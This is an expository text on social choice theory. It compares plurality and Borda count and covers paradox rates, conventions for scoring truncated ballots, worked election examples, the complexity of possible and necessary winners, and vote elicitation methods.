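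The paradox can also occur in small committees. Kamwa reports that Andrew Colman and Ian Pountney calculated in 1978 that its probability with seven voters is 1.8% under impartial culture. It happens when three voters rank A first, two rank B first, two rank C first, and the four who prefer B or C all rank A last. It is impossible with eight voters. If A has three first places, B and C share the other five, so one of them has at least three and A isn't the sole plurality winner. If A has four, no majority can prefer B or C to A. With 301 voters, the probability is 2.9%.

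A weaker version, in which exactly one losing candidate beats the plurality winner head-to-head, is far more common. It occurs in 27.6% of elections in the same calculation for 301 voters. Adding the strong cases brings the total to 30.5%, close to the 30.9% for large electorates that follows from the results of Merlin and colleagues. Kamwa's own total is 34.3%, but it counts the strong cases twice.

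### What recorded elections show

Colman and Pountney also looked for these effects in the British general election of 1966. Using survey data on voters' rankings, they examined 261 three-candidate constituency contests. In 15 of them, or 5.7%, at least one losing candidate would have beaten the plurality winner head-to-head. The rate under impartial culture is more than five times as high.

Borda might have elected the plurality winner in some of these 15 contests and someone else in some of the other 246, so 15 isn't a direct count of disagreements between the two rules. For a rough estimate, suppose that Borda disagreed with plurality in all 15. Under impartial culture, Borda also fails to elect about 5% of the plurality winners who are Condorcet winners. Applying that rate to the other 246 contests would add about 12 disagreements, for a total of 27, or about 10% of all the contests.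 That is less than half the rate under impartial culture, and it is probably still too high, since the 5% comes from a model with unusually close contests.

In *On the Gap between Outcomes of Voting Rules*, Mathur and Bhattacharyya note that studies of real-world data have often found common voting rules in perfect agreement. This suggests that voting rules disagree less often in practice than in random profiles, but it doesn't establish how often plurality and Borda disagree.

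Such rates are hard to establish because most elections use one rule and don't collect the information another would need. Researchers have to reconstruct the missing preferences from surveys or incomplete ballots. Gehrlein and Lepelley cite work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who analysed four data sets and found that small changes in the reconstruction model could change the majority ranking of the candidates. Borda scores are sums of head-to-head votes, so these changes could also affect them. The British figure also depends on how well the surveys represented each constituency.

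### Why random profiles differ from real electorates

Under impartial culture, the leads that decide elections are small and random, so the two rules often put different candidates ahead. With three candidates and a million voters, the difference between two candidates' plurality scores has a standard deviation of about 816 votes, or less than 0.1% of the electorate.

In a real electorate, some candidates are usually more popular than others, and their leads grow in proportion to the number of voters. In a Mallows model with the central ranking A-B-C and φ = 0.5, A gets on average 57% of first places, B 29% and C 14%. Their average Borda points per ballot are 1.43, 1.00 and 0.57. With only 100 voters, both rules elect A more than 99% of the time. More generally, Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski prove in *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions* that if two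 scoring rules have the same single expected winner, the probability that both elect that candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast as voters are added.

Gehrlein and Lepelley therefore treat impartial culture as exaggerating how often paradoxes occur. They argue that a paradox that is rare under impartial culture should be very rare in practice. This is reasonable for elections in general, but it doesn't set an upper limit for every electorate. The two rules can have different expected winners, in which case disagreement becomes more likely as the number of voters grows.

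The two rules can agree or disagree when preferences are single-peaked, as is often assumed in models of left-right politics. Suppose A is on the left, B in the centre and C on the right, and no voter ranks B last. Four rankings are possible: A-B-C, B-A-C, B-C-A and C-B-A. Mousseau and colleagues study two ways of drawing these rankings at random. In one, all four are equally likely, so B gets half the first places and the highest average Borda score, and both rules almost always elect B in a large electorate.

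The other method first chooses each voter's favourite, with equal probability for A, B and C, and then fills in the rest of the ranking. Each candidate gets a third of the first places on average, so plurality elects B only a third of the time. B is second on every ballot that doesn't rank B first, so B averages 1.33 Borda points, against 0.83 each for A and C, and Borda almost always elects B. The two rules therefore disagree in about two thirds of large elections, almost three times as often as under impartial culture.

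## Choosing a winner from ballots that rank only a few candidates

Some elections limit how many candidates a voter may rank. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) mention Minneapolis, where voters can rank at most three candidates for the city council, and Kiribati, where members of the legislature each rank four colleagues to nominate candidates for president. In other elections, voters may rank everyone, but many stop early. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) calls any incomplete ranking a truncated ballot, and a ballot with only one name a bullet vote. How a Borda count scores unlisted candidates can affect both who wins and how people vote.

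### Three ways to score unranked candidates

Suppose a voter lists j of the m candidates. Three conventions are common:

- Zero scoring gives the listed candidates their usual m−1, m−2, down to m−j points, and everyone else 0.
- Averaging, which Dummett proposed, gives the listed candidates the same points but divides the unused points equally among the others, who get (m−j−1)/2 each.
- Emerson's scale, named after Peter Emerson, gives the listed candidates j, j−1, down to 1, and everyone else 0.

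With four candidates, a ballot that lists A and then B gives these points:

| Convention | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero scoring | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emerson's scale | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Emerson's scale is less harsh on short ballots than it looks, because adding one point for every candidate turns its 2, 1, 0, 0 into 3, 2, 1, 1 without changing any candidate's lead over another. In effect, the scale puts all the unlisted candidates in the next place after the list, while zero scoring puts them all in last place. In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss therefore call zero scoring "pessimistic" and the 3, 2, 1, 1 version "optimistic".

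The name "modified Borda count" is ambiguous. Fox and Bruyns use it for Emerson's scale, while Ayadi and colleagues use it for zero scoring and call the averaging method the "average score modified Borda Count". Anyone comparing published results has to check how each paper assigns points.

Zero scoring also has two versions, which give last place either 0 points or 1. Unlike with complete ballots, the choice can change the result, because in the second version an unlisted candidate gets fewer points than one ranked last. In an example from Fox and Bruyns, two voters list only A, two rank the candidates B-C-A and one ranks them C-B-A. If a complete ballot earns 3, 2 and 1 points, A wins with 9 points against 8 for B and 7 for C. If it earns 2, 1 and 0, B wins with 5 points against 4 each for A and C. Below, "zero scoring" means the version with 0 for last place unless stated otherwise.

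### The 62-voter example with short ballots

In the 62-voter election, A wins under plurality and D wins under Borda. If every voter lists only two candidates, the ballots are A-D (20 voters), B-C (10), C-D (15) and D-C (17). The scores are:

| Convention | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero scoring | 60 | 30 | 99 | 121 |
| Averaging | 81 | 56 | 109 | 126 |
| Emerson's scale | 40 | 20 | 57 | 69 |
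| Full rankings | 77 | 45 | 119 | 131 |

All three conventions elect D and put the other candidates in the correct order. D's strength comes from its 35 second places, which the top-2 ballots record. These ballots omit only the order of third and fourth place, which is worth one point per ballot.

With top-1 ballots, every convention elects A. Each ballot gives its one listed candidate a fixed number of points more than everyone else, so the candidates finish in order of first-place votes. Borda count therefore ranks the candidates the same way as plurality for any set of top-1 ballots.

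When all voters list the same number of candidates, the conventions differ only in how much a lower listed place is worth compared with a first place. If each voter lists two of four candidates, a second place adds 67% as many points as a first place, relative to being unlisted, under zero scoring, 60% under averaging and 50% on Emerson's scale. With 20 candidates, the figures are 95%, 90% and 50%. Zero scoring and averaging are then almost the same rule, and both come close to counting how many voters list each candidate. Emerson's scale still gives a first place twice the weight of a second.

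### Incentives to list only one candidate

If voters may choose the length of their lists, the conventions also create different incentives. Take three candidates and a voter with the ranking A-B-C. The table shows how far the ballot puts one candidate ahead of another:

| Ballot | A over B | A over C | B over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ranking | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A only, zero scoring | 2 | 2 | 0 |
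| A only, averaging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A only, Emerson's scale | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under zero scoring, a bullet vote for A doubles the lead the ballot gives A over B and leaves A's lead over C unchanged. The voter gives up only the chance to help B against C. Under averaging, a bullet vote is risky because A gains half a point relative to B but loses half a point relative to C. On Emerson's scale, A gains nothing relative to B and loses a point relative to C.

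These differences can change the winner. In the five-voter election described earlier, three voters rank the candidates A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, and B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If the three A supporters cast bullet votes instead, A wins under zero scoring by 6 points to 4, and two bullet votes would be enough for A to win. Under averaging, A wins by 6 to 5.5, but only if all three cast bullet votes. On Emerson's scale, B still wins by one point, the same margin as with full rankings.

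Under Emerson's scale, a voter cannot get a winner they prefer by shortening their list. Shortening a list can close the gap between two candidates, but it never widens the gap or reverses their order. If a shorter list changes the winner, the new winner must have gained on the old one, which can happen only if the voter ranks the new winner below the old one. Kamwa had already proved this result, as Fox and Bruyns report. Emerson objects that zero scoring gives voters an incentive to shorten their lists, and that if enough of them do so, the election turns into a plurality vote.

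The protection weakens the ballots of voters who really don't know more than one or two candidates. With ten candidates, a complete ranking puts the voter's favourite between 1 and 9 points ahead of each rival, but a bullet vote on Emerson's scale puts the favourite only 1 point ahead of everyone. Fox and Bruyns object that this could push people into ranking candidates arbitrarily, and they prefer averaging. They also point out that with five candidates, using 5 points down to 1, a complete ballot gives 15 points in total, while a ballot with three names gives 12 under zero scoring and only 6 on Emerson's scale. But the result depends on the leads between candidates, which do shrink on Emerson's scale, rather than on these totals. Adding 2 points for every candidate would raise Emerson's total from 6 to 16 without changing the ballot's effect on the result.

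The amount of truncation needed to change the result of a large election depends on the margins. In Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022, about 30% of ballots listed only one of the three main candidates. Mary Peltola had the most first places and Nick Begich the fewest, but Begich would have won under all five versions of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tested. Under zero scoring with 3, 2 and 1 points for a complete ballot, Peltola would have won if 23,037 of her supporters who ranked Begich second, nearly half of that group, had listed only her. Under averaging, no amount of truncation would have made her the winner.

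### An election decided by the convention

The 2022 election for District 6 of the Alaska House of Representatives was much closer. Sarah Vance, a Republican, received 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes, or 52%. Her opponents were two independents, Louis Flora with 4,208 and Ginger Bryant with 351. Fox and Bruyns found that Vance wins under zero scoring, while Flora wins under averaging and Emerson's scale.

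If a complete ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points, zero scoring puts Vance ahead of Flora by 1,007 points. Averaging and Emerson's scale reverse this result because 3,907 voters listed only Vance, while 1,708 listed only Flora. Compared with zero scoring, averaging reduces the lead each of these ballots gives its candidate by half a point. Vance loses a net 1,099.5 points, so Flora wins by 92.5. Emerson's scale reduces the lead by a full point per ballot, so Flora wins by 1,192.

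Among the 421 US elections in the study, this is the only one in which a candidate with a majority of first places loses under more than one version of the Borda count, so such cases are evidently rare. But the convention for scoring unranked candidates also affects how often plurality and Borda appear to disagree in practice. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 study by McCune and McCune in which plurality and one variation of the Borda count elected the same candidate in about 76% of US ranked-choice elections, the lowest agreement of any two methods compared.

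### What each convention assumes

Three voters are enough to make all three conventions disagree. In an example by Terzopoulou and Endriss, one voter lists A and then B, one lists only B, and one has the complete ranking C-D-A-B:

| Convention | A | B | C | D | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero scoring | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Averaging | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | A and B |
| Emerson's scale, as 3, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | A and C |

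Terzopoulou and Endriss explain the difference between these rules using head-to-head comparisons. With complete rankings, Borda picks the same winner whether one adds a point for each rival below a candidate, subtracts a point for each rival above, or does both. With truncated ballots, some comparisons are missing, so the three methods can pick different winners. Counting only the rivals known to be below a candidate leads to zero scoring, counting only those known to be above leads to Emerson's scale, and counting both leads to averaging.

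The two authors then ask which general principles, or axioms, single out each convention. They start from a "Borda class" of rules in which listed candidates always get m−1, m−2 and so on, and unlisted candidates all get the same lower score. Six axioms define this class. Four are standard for scoring rules:

- The voters' names don't matter.
- The candidates' names don't matter.
- If two groups of voters have winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the groups vote together.
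- A large enough group can always impose its own choice on a smaller one, except for breaking a tie within that choice.

Under the fifth axiom, a winner that moves above another candidate on a ballot becomes the only winner. The sixth applies when all voters put the same set of candidates, strictly ranked, above the rest. If every pair in that set ties head-to-head, the rule must treat all the candidates in the set alike, which forces the equal steps between places.

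Within this class, only zero scoring gives an unlisted candidate the same points regardless of how many others are unlisted. Only the optimistic rule, equivalent to Emerson's scale, gives the last candidate on a list the same points it would get if the voter left it off. Only averaging declares all candidates tied whenever every pair is tied head-to-head. This condition is the cancellation axiom that H. Peyton Young used in 1974 to characterise the original Borda count.

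Fox and Bruyns prove that averaging also keeps the Borda count's guarantee that a Condorcet loser cannot win. Replacing each truncated ballot with two complete ones that list the unranked candidates in opposite orders, and counting each originally complete ballot twice, doubles every candidate's score under averaging and every head-to-head margin. A Condorcet loser who won under averaging would therefore also win an ordinary Borda count, which is impossible.

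The other two conventions do not give this protection. Terzopoulou and Endriss describe an election with nine voters and four candidates in which four voters list only A and five rank A last. Under zero scoring, A gets 12 points, and the five complete ballots can be arranged so that the other three candidates get 10 each. A then wins despite losing head-to-head to each rival by five votes to four. On Emerson's scale, a Condorcet loser can win if most of the voters who prefer its rivals cast bullet votes. In an example by Fox and Bruyns, two voters rank the candidates A-B-C, two rank them A-C-B, five list only B and five list only C. A wins with 12 points to 11 for each of the others, though it loses head-to-head to both by five votes to four.

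Given these results, averaging is the natural choice for staying close to Borda's use of head-to-head votes, but Emerson's scale is a stronger defence against strategic bullet voting.

### How often short ballots find the Borda winner

Ayadi and colleagues tested how well top-k ballots predict the winner that complete rankings would produce. For each setting, they drew 1,000 random profiles with seven candidates and 100 to 500 voters, then compared the true Borda winner with the winner from the truncated ballots. They report results for averaging because zero scoring performed very similarly.

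The table shows how often the two winners matched in Mallows profiles. The second column gives the expected share of candidate pairs on which a voter disagrees with the central ranking, calculated for seven candidates.

| φ | Expected disagreement | Top-1, 100 voters | Top-1, 500 voters | Top-2, 100 voters | Top-2, 500 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 32% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
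| 0.8 | 39% | 77% | 96% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 59% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| 1 (impartial culture) | 50% | 43% | 40% | 58% | 58% |

The top-1 columns also show how often plurality and Borda agree. Under impartial culture, they agreed 40% to 45% of the time for all five electorate sizes, within the 39% to 49% range calculated earlier for large elections. Top-2 ballots raised the rate to between 56% and 60%. More voters increase the rate only when φ is below 1 and the electorate therefore has a common favourite.

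One can calculate how much a longer list helps under impartial culture. Let ρ be the correlation between a candidate's full Borda score and its score from top-k ballots under averaging. The only variation that averaging misses is the variation among the m−k unlisted places, which gives

ρ² = 1 − [(m−k−1)(m−k)(m−k+1)] / [(m−1)m(m+1)].

For k = 1, this reduces to 3/(m+1), the square of the correlation between plurality and Borda scores. With seven candidates, ρ is 0.61 for top-1 ballots, 0.80 for top-2 and 0.91 for top-3. With 20 candidates, ρ is only 0.52 for top-2 ballots, and voters have to list six candidates for it to reach about 0.80. When there are many candidates, ρ is roughly determined by the proportion of them that voters list.

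Ayadi and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of candidates each voter could rank that still gave the right winner in all 1,000 profiles, with up to 20 candidates. At φ = 0.7, first choices were enough with either 1,000 or 2,000 voters. At φ = 0.8, first choices were enough with 2,000 voters, but 1,000 voters had to rank their top two. At φ = 0.9, voters had to rank about 70% of the candidates (14 of 20) when there were 1,000 voters and about 40% (8 of 20) when there were 2,000. Under impartial culture, voters had to rank m−1 of the m candidates.

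That last result seems more pessimistic than earlier work by Filmus and Oren, who took a probabilistic approach to the same problem in *Efficient Voting via The Top-k Elicitation Scheme*. Ayadi and colleagues report that Filmus and Oren's experiments found fairly small values of k to be accurate even under impartial culture. The two findings are compatible because being right in most profiles is much easier than being right in all 1,000. In *Efficient Vote Elicitation under Candidate Uncertainty*, Oren, Filmus and Boutilier (2013) derived bounds on the k needed for both plurality and Borda when some candidates may turn out to be unavailable. In that situation, even plurality can need more than first choices.

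The harmonic rule gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. First choices alone identified the harmonic winner in 70% to 74% of impartial culture profiles, far more often than they identified the Borda winner, because the harmonic rule gives much less weight to lower places.

Ayadi and colleagues used real ballots from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election, a data set with 12 candidates and 3,662 voters. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size and cut each ballot to its top few candidates. With 50 voters and top-3 ballots, they recovered the Borda winner about 75% of the time and the harmonic rule's winner 92% of the time. Accuracy rose with the number of voters, and fewer voters were needed when ballots ranked more candidates.

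Ayadi and colleagues conclude that a very small k is enough in practice. The evidence supports this for large electorates with a clear common favourite. The evidence is weaker for committees and close contests, and their Mallows profiles don't cover an electorate divided into camps.

### How much worse the wrong winner can be

Picking the wrong candidate matters less if that candidate's true Borda score is almost as high as the winner's. Ayadi and colleagues therefore also study the ratio between the two scores. Under zero scoring with top-k ballots and k of at least 2, the true winner's score can be up to

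k/(m−1) + 2m(m−k−1) / (k(2m−k−1))

times the score of the candidate chosen. With ten candidates and top-3 ballots, this is 3/9 + 120/48, or about 2.8.

A top-3 ballot gives 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 points, so in the worst case, where all ten candidates tie, each averages 2.4 points per voter. Suppose A and B get all their points from first places, on about 27% of ballots each, and a tie-break chooses A. Each is missing from the other 73% of ballots, where A's true position could always be last and B's always fourth. With full rankings, A would still average 2.4 points per voter, but B would average 2.4 + 0.733 × 6 = 6.8, which is 2.8 times as high.

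Averaging has a worse guarantee. The same construction gives a ratio of 3 for ten candidates and top-3 ballots, and the proven upper limit is 6. For a fixed k, the worst ratio under either convention grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

No other way of counting top-k ballots has a better guarantee than zero scoring. Bentert and Skowron (2019) proved this independently in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*. They express the guarantee as the share of the best score that a method is sure to achieve. For ten candidates and top-3 ballots, that share is 1/2.8, or about 36%.

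On particular ballots, though, zero scoring doesn't always pick the safest winner. Bentert and Skowron give an example with six candidates and five top-3 ballots: B-E-A twice, and B-D-A, C-E-A and D-A-C once each. Zero scoring gives A 16 points and B 15. A appears on every ballot, so 16 is its exact score, but B could score up to 19 if the two voters who left it off rank it fourth. Choosing A therefore guarantees only 16/19, or 84%, of the highest score under full rankings, while choosing B guarantees 15/16, or 94%, since no other candidate can score more than 16. Bentert and Skowron's method compares these lowest and highest possible scores and elects B.

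In their simulations with 50 candidates, this method, zero scoring and averaging performed almost equally well, with averaging slightly ahead. Ayadi and colleagues also found typical ratios much better than the worst case. The guarantee is therefore a weak reason to prefer zero scoring to averaging in ordinary elections.

Bentert and Skowron found a larger difference between asking voters to rank their 2, 5 or 8 favourites and asking them to rank 2, 5 or 8 candidates chosen at random. They simulated 500 elections for each setting, with between 10 and 1,000 voters. Ranking favourites led to higher Borda scores under impartial culture and random single-peaked preferences. Random subsets did clearly better when voters ranked candidates by distance on a line or came from a mixture of three Mallows models.

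Bentert and Skowron recommend having each voter rank a random subset of the candidates for Borda when there are more than a few hundred voters. A likely reason is that with 50 candidates, a widely acceptable compromise may appear on very few top-2 lists, whereas random subsets include every candidate about equally often. Finding the plurality winner as well still requires asking voters for their first choices.

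### Asking for more places only where they matter

Voters can list different numbers of candidates. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) study a procedure that asks one voter at a time for their next-best candidate and stops when the answers determine the winner with certainty. They compare the number of questions asked with the fewest that someone who already knew all the rankings could ask to establish the winner. The largest possible ratio of the first number to the second is the procedure's competitive ratio.

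For plurality, asking every voter for a first choice has a competitive ratio of 2, and no method can achieve a lower ratio. When fewer than half the voters have given their first choices, the winner is still uncertain, because all the remaining voters might support the same rival.

Under Borda, asking all voters for their first choice, then their second, and so on can take far more questions than necessary. Suppose there are 101 voters and ten candidates. Fifty voters rank A first and B second, fifty rank B first and A second, and the last voter ranks A ninth and B tenth. After two rounds, only A and B can still win, and only the last voter's preference between them is unknown. Finding the winner takes 909 questions in total if everyone is still questioned in each round, but only 209 if just the last voter is questioned from then on.

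Shah and Yu's "level pruning" method drops voters who have already listed every candidate still in contention. Its competitive ratio for Borda grows no faster than m^(2/3), and their more elaborate method lowers this bound to the square root of m. No method can have a ratio below 3. In their experiments on real election data, level pruning needed fewer questions than these guarantees suggest.

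## Checking whether the missing rankings could change the winner

Incomplete ballots are sometimes enough to determine the Borda winner. This happens when one candidate is a necessary winner, meaning that the candidate wins however the missing rankings are filled in. A possible winner wins under at least one way of filling them in. Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced both concepts in 2005. Often there are several possible winners and no necessary winner.

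### Lowest and highest possible scores

The simplest check is to work out the range of scores each candidate could have. A candidate's lowest possible score comes from placing them as low as each ballot allows, and their highest from placing them as high as each ballot allows. A candidate is a necessary winner if their lowest score is above every rival's highest score, and cannot win if their highest score is below some rival's lowest score. Shah and Yu use the second condition to decide which candidates are still in contention.

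In the 62-voter election, the Borda scores have these ranges:

| Candidate | First choices only | Top-2 ballots | Full rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60–144 | 60–102 | 77 |
| B | 30–134 | 30–82 | 45 |
| C | 45–139 | 99–119 | 119 |
| D | 51–141 | 121–131 | 131 |

With first choices alone, all four candidates are possible Borda winners. Even B, with only 10 first places, wins if the other 52 voters all rank B second, because B then has 134 points and A has at most 112. With top-2 ballots, D has at least 121 points and C at most 119, so D is the necessary winner, however voters order third and fourth place. There is then no need to choose a convention for scoring unlisted candidates.

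For top-k ballots, comparing these ranges is an exact test for a necessary winner. If a ballot lists neither of two candidates, one can come directly after the list while the other comes last, so both extremes can occur together. The comparison may not be exact for other kinds of incomplete ballot. For example, if there are four candidates and a voter says only that A is better than B, A could be third, with 1 point, and B could be second, with 2 points, but not on the same ballot. Comparing the separate ranges would therefore allow for B scoring a point more than A on this ballot, which is impossible because the voter prefers A.

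Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, avoid this error by finding the completion of each ballot that most helps B relative to A, then adding up the score differences between A and B. A is a necessary winner if it stays ahead when this calculation is repeated for every rival.

Ranges can also fail to exclude a candidate who cannot win. Suppose five voters put A and C above B without saying which of the two they prefer, two rank B-A-C, and two rank B-C-A. B has exactly 8 points, and A and C could each have from 7 to 12, so the ranges do not rule B out. But A and C always have 19 points between them, so one of them has at least 10 and B cannot win.

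*Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) restates a theorem by Schwartz, originally about which teams in a sports league can still finish first. If the missing data are pairwise results, a candidate cannot win or tie for first exactly when some group of rivals is certain to have a higher average Borda score than the candidate's highest possible score. Results between members of the group do not affect its average, because one member's win is another's loss.

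### When first choices settle the Borda winner

Suppose each voter has named only a first choice. Candidate x has t first places and a rival has u. In the worst case for x, everyone else ranks x last, so x has (m−1)t points. The rival does best by coming second on every ballot that does not rank it first, which gives it (m−2)n + u points. Both can happen at once, so x is certain to win the Borda count exactly when

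(m−1)t > (m−2)n + u

for every rival. Only the rival with the most first places needs checking.

The condition is hardest to meet when everyone who does not support x supports the same rival. Then u = n − t, and the condition becomes t > n(m−1)/m, which is the threshold Borda found.

A slightly smaller share can be enough if the remaining first places are spread among the rivals. If they are split equally, the threshold falls to (m²−3m+3)/(m²−2m+2), which is 60% instead of 67% with three candidates, 70% instead of 75% with four, and 89% instead of 90% with ten. Below these shares, it is never possible to prove who the Borda winner is from first choices alone. In the 62-voter election, 47 first places would guarantee a Borda win, and A has only 20.

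### Choosing the candidate with the smallest possible shortfall

If there is no necessary winner, choosing a candidate requires another criterion. Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, proposed minimax regret. A candidate's maximum regret is the furthest it could fall behind the highest score under any completion of the rankings, and they choose the candidate with the smallest maximum regret. A candidate whose maximum regret is zero wins or ties under every completion.

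With first choices only, the formula from the last section also gives the largest possible shortfall of x. If no candidate is certain to win, it is

(m−2)n + u − (m−1)t,

where u is the number of first places of x's strongest rival. In the 62-voter election, the shortfalls are 124 + 17 − 60 = 81 for A, 124 + 20 − 51 = 93 for D, 99 for C and 114 for B, so minimax regret selects A.

The plurality winner always minimises this shortfall because it has the largest t and its strongest rival is only the runner-up, while every other candidate's strongest rival is the plurality winner. But the guarantee can be weak. A possible shortfall of 81 points is large when the average score is 93, and with full rankings A is 54 points behind D.

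With top-2 ballots, D's maximum regret falls to zero, so minimax regret selects D instead. The choice of questions can therefore change the winner even if every voter answers truthfully. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) studies how someone could exploit this by collecting only the parts of voters' true preferences that make a favoured candidate win. A supporter of A who knew the full rankings would want to collect only first choices.

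Minimax regret can also select a candidate who cannot win. In the nine-voter example, B has 8 points and a rival could have 12, so B's maximum regret is 4. A and C each have a maximum regret of 5, because either could end up with 7 points to the other's 12. B is therefore the minimax choice, although B loses under every completion.

Lu and Boutilier give a similar example for a rule that awards one point to each of a voter's top two candidates. They don't regard it as a problem, because each possible winner could be a worse choice than the compromise. This defence is reasonable if the score measures how good a candidate is for the voters, but it doesn't help an organisation whose rules require the Borda winner. For anyone who insists on a possible winner, Lu and Boutilier suggest choosing the one with the lowest maximum regret.

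### The plurality winner's expected Borda score

Minimax regret guards against the worst completion, however implausible. One can instead average over the completions. Suppose that, given a voter's first choice, every order of the other candidates is equally likely. If x is not first on a ballot, it is equally likely to earn any number of points from 0 to m−2, or (m−2)/2 on average. With t first places, x's expected Borda score is

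(m−1)t + (n−t)(m−2)/2 = n(m−2)/2 + mt/2.

Each first-place vote adds m/2 points to a candidate's expected Borda score, so the plurality winner has the highest expected score. The averaging convention for short ballots gives the same totals. In the 62-voter election, the totals are 102 for A, 96 for D, 92 for C and 82 for B.

The assumption can be weaker than equal likelihood. It is enough that each candidate's supporters give all the other candidates the same average position. But even this fails when second choices cluster. If the remaining places were random, about 15 of the 45 voters who don't rank D first would rank D second, but 35 do.

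The assumption can be very misleading. If voters filled in their remaining places independently and at random, A's lead over D would average 6 points, with a standard deviation of about 8.6. D actually leads by 54 points, which is about seven standard deviations from that average.

Much weaker clustering would be enough to change the choice. Suppose C and D are political allies, and a share p of each one's supporters rank the other second, while everything else stays random. A has the highest expected score when p is one third, but D has the highest once p is above about 46%. If p is 100%, D's expected score is 111 and A's is 86. Party labels or a small survey might reveal an alliance like this.

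Doucette and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the missing preferences and then counted the completed ballots, as Lu and Boutilier report in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (2019). The method has no theoretical guarantee, so its results depend on how well the predictions fit the electorate. Bachrach and colleagues studied the simpler probabilistic question of how many of the possible ways to fill in the missing rankings make a given candidate win. Counting these exactly is computationally hard, but random sampling gives a good approximation.

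### Why possible winners are hard to find under Borda

For ballots with arbitrary gaps, necessary winners are easy to find under every scoring rule, but deciding whether a candidate is a possible winner under Borda is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed completion in which the candidate wins, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly as the election grows, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Konczak and Lang had claimed fast methods for finding both kinds of winner under every scoring rule, but Xia and Conitzer found a mistake in the proofs.

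Testing for a necessary winner and testing for a possible winner differ in how many rivals one has to consider at once. Candidate x is not a necessary winner if any one rival can catch up with x under some completion, so one can check each rival separately, choosing the completion of each ballot that is worst for x against that rival. To show that x is a possible winner, one must find a single completion that keeps every rival behind x.

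Under plurality, this is still easy. One puts x first on every ballot that allows it. x can then win if the remaining ballots can put other candidates first without giving any of them more first places than x. *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections* (Betzler and Dorn, 2009) treats this as a network flow problem, in which ballots send their first places to candidates with limited capacity. Fast algorithms for such problems have existed for decades.

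Under Borda, moving one candidate down a ballot moves others up. Xia and Conitzer's proof uses ballots with only four missing comparisons each. On each ballot, a strong rival of x can rank above or below a block of four candidates, three of whom are also serious rivals of x. If the strong rival moves from above the block to below it, it loses four points, but those three each gain one.

For x to win, the strong rival must drop on a certain number of ballots, but each of the other serious rivals can gain only one point before x loses its lead. The chosen ballots must therefore include each of these rivals exactly once. Finding such ballots is an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets.

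Betzler and Dorn proved that the problem is NP-complete for nearly all common scoring rules. It is easy for plurality and antiplurality, and they left open one rule, which gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for every place in between. Baumeister and Rothe (2011), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, showed that the problem is NP-complete for that rule too. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) states the combined result for "pure" scoring rules, which include the usual ones. Necessary winners are easy to find for all pure rules, but possible winners are easy to find only for plurality and antiplurality.

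According to *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020), the possible-winner problem for Borda remains NP-complete even when voters sort candidates into ranked tiers or rank only some favourites and some least-liked candidates. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) finds the same contrast when parties have not yet chosen their nominees, with necessary winners easy to identify and possible winners hard.

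These results matter less for elections with few candidates, because the proofs rely on the number of candidates growing without limit. If that number is fixed and every vote has equal weight, fast methods exist for both problems, as Xia and Conitzer note. Even with many candidates, the hardness does not stop anyone from confirming that a candidate has already won.

### Asking voters only where it matters

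Election organizers can also use the test for a necessary winner to decide when to stop asking voters for more information. Kalech and colleagues asked every voter for their next-best candidate in each round and stopped once the result was certain. Lu and Boutilier report that this reduced the number of candidates voters had to rank by up to 10–40% in small elections, with larger reductions when voters agreed more.

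Lu and Boutilier's method, the "current solution strategy", queries one voter at a time. It finds the candidate with the lowest maximum regret and the rival who could beat that candidate by the most. It then queries the voter whose answer could most reduce the rival's possible lead, and recalculates after each answer.

In the 62-voter election, A is the minimax choice based on first choices alone, and D is its strongest rival. Asking a supporter of B or C for a second choice could reduce D's possible lead over A by 3 points, while asking a supporter of D could reduce it by 2 and a supporter of A by 1, so the method starts with supporters of B and C. Once all 25 of them have answered, D is the minimax choice, though it could trail C by as many as 58 points.

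Supporters of A are now the most useful to ask, since each could reduce C's possible lead by 3 points. All 20 name D as their second choice, which raises D's lowest possible score to 121, while A and C can reach at most 119 and B at most 99. This makes D the necessary winner after 62 + 25 + 20 = 107 questions, without asking D's supporters for a second choice. Collecting top-2 ballots from everyone would take 124 questions, and full rankings would take 186.

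Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on the 3,662 complete ballots from Dublin North. They compared it with random questions and with a method that always asks for as much new information as possible, whether or not it bears on the result. The table shows the average number of questions per voter needed to find a certain Borda winner:

| Data and type of question | Current solution strategy | Most new information | Random | Full ranking |
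| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi, comparing two candidates | 11.8 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 25 |
| Sushi, naming the next-best | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 9 |
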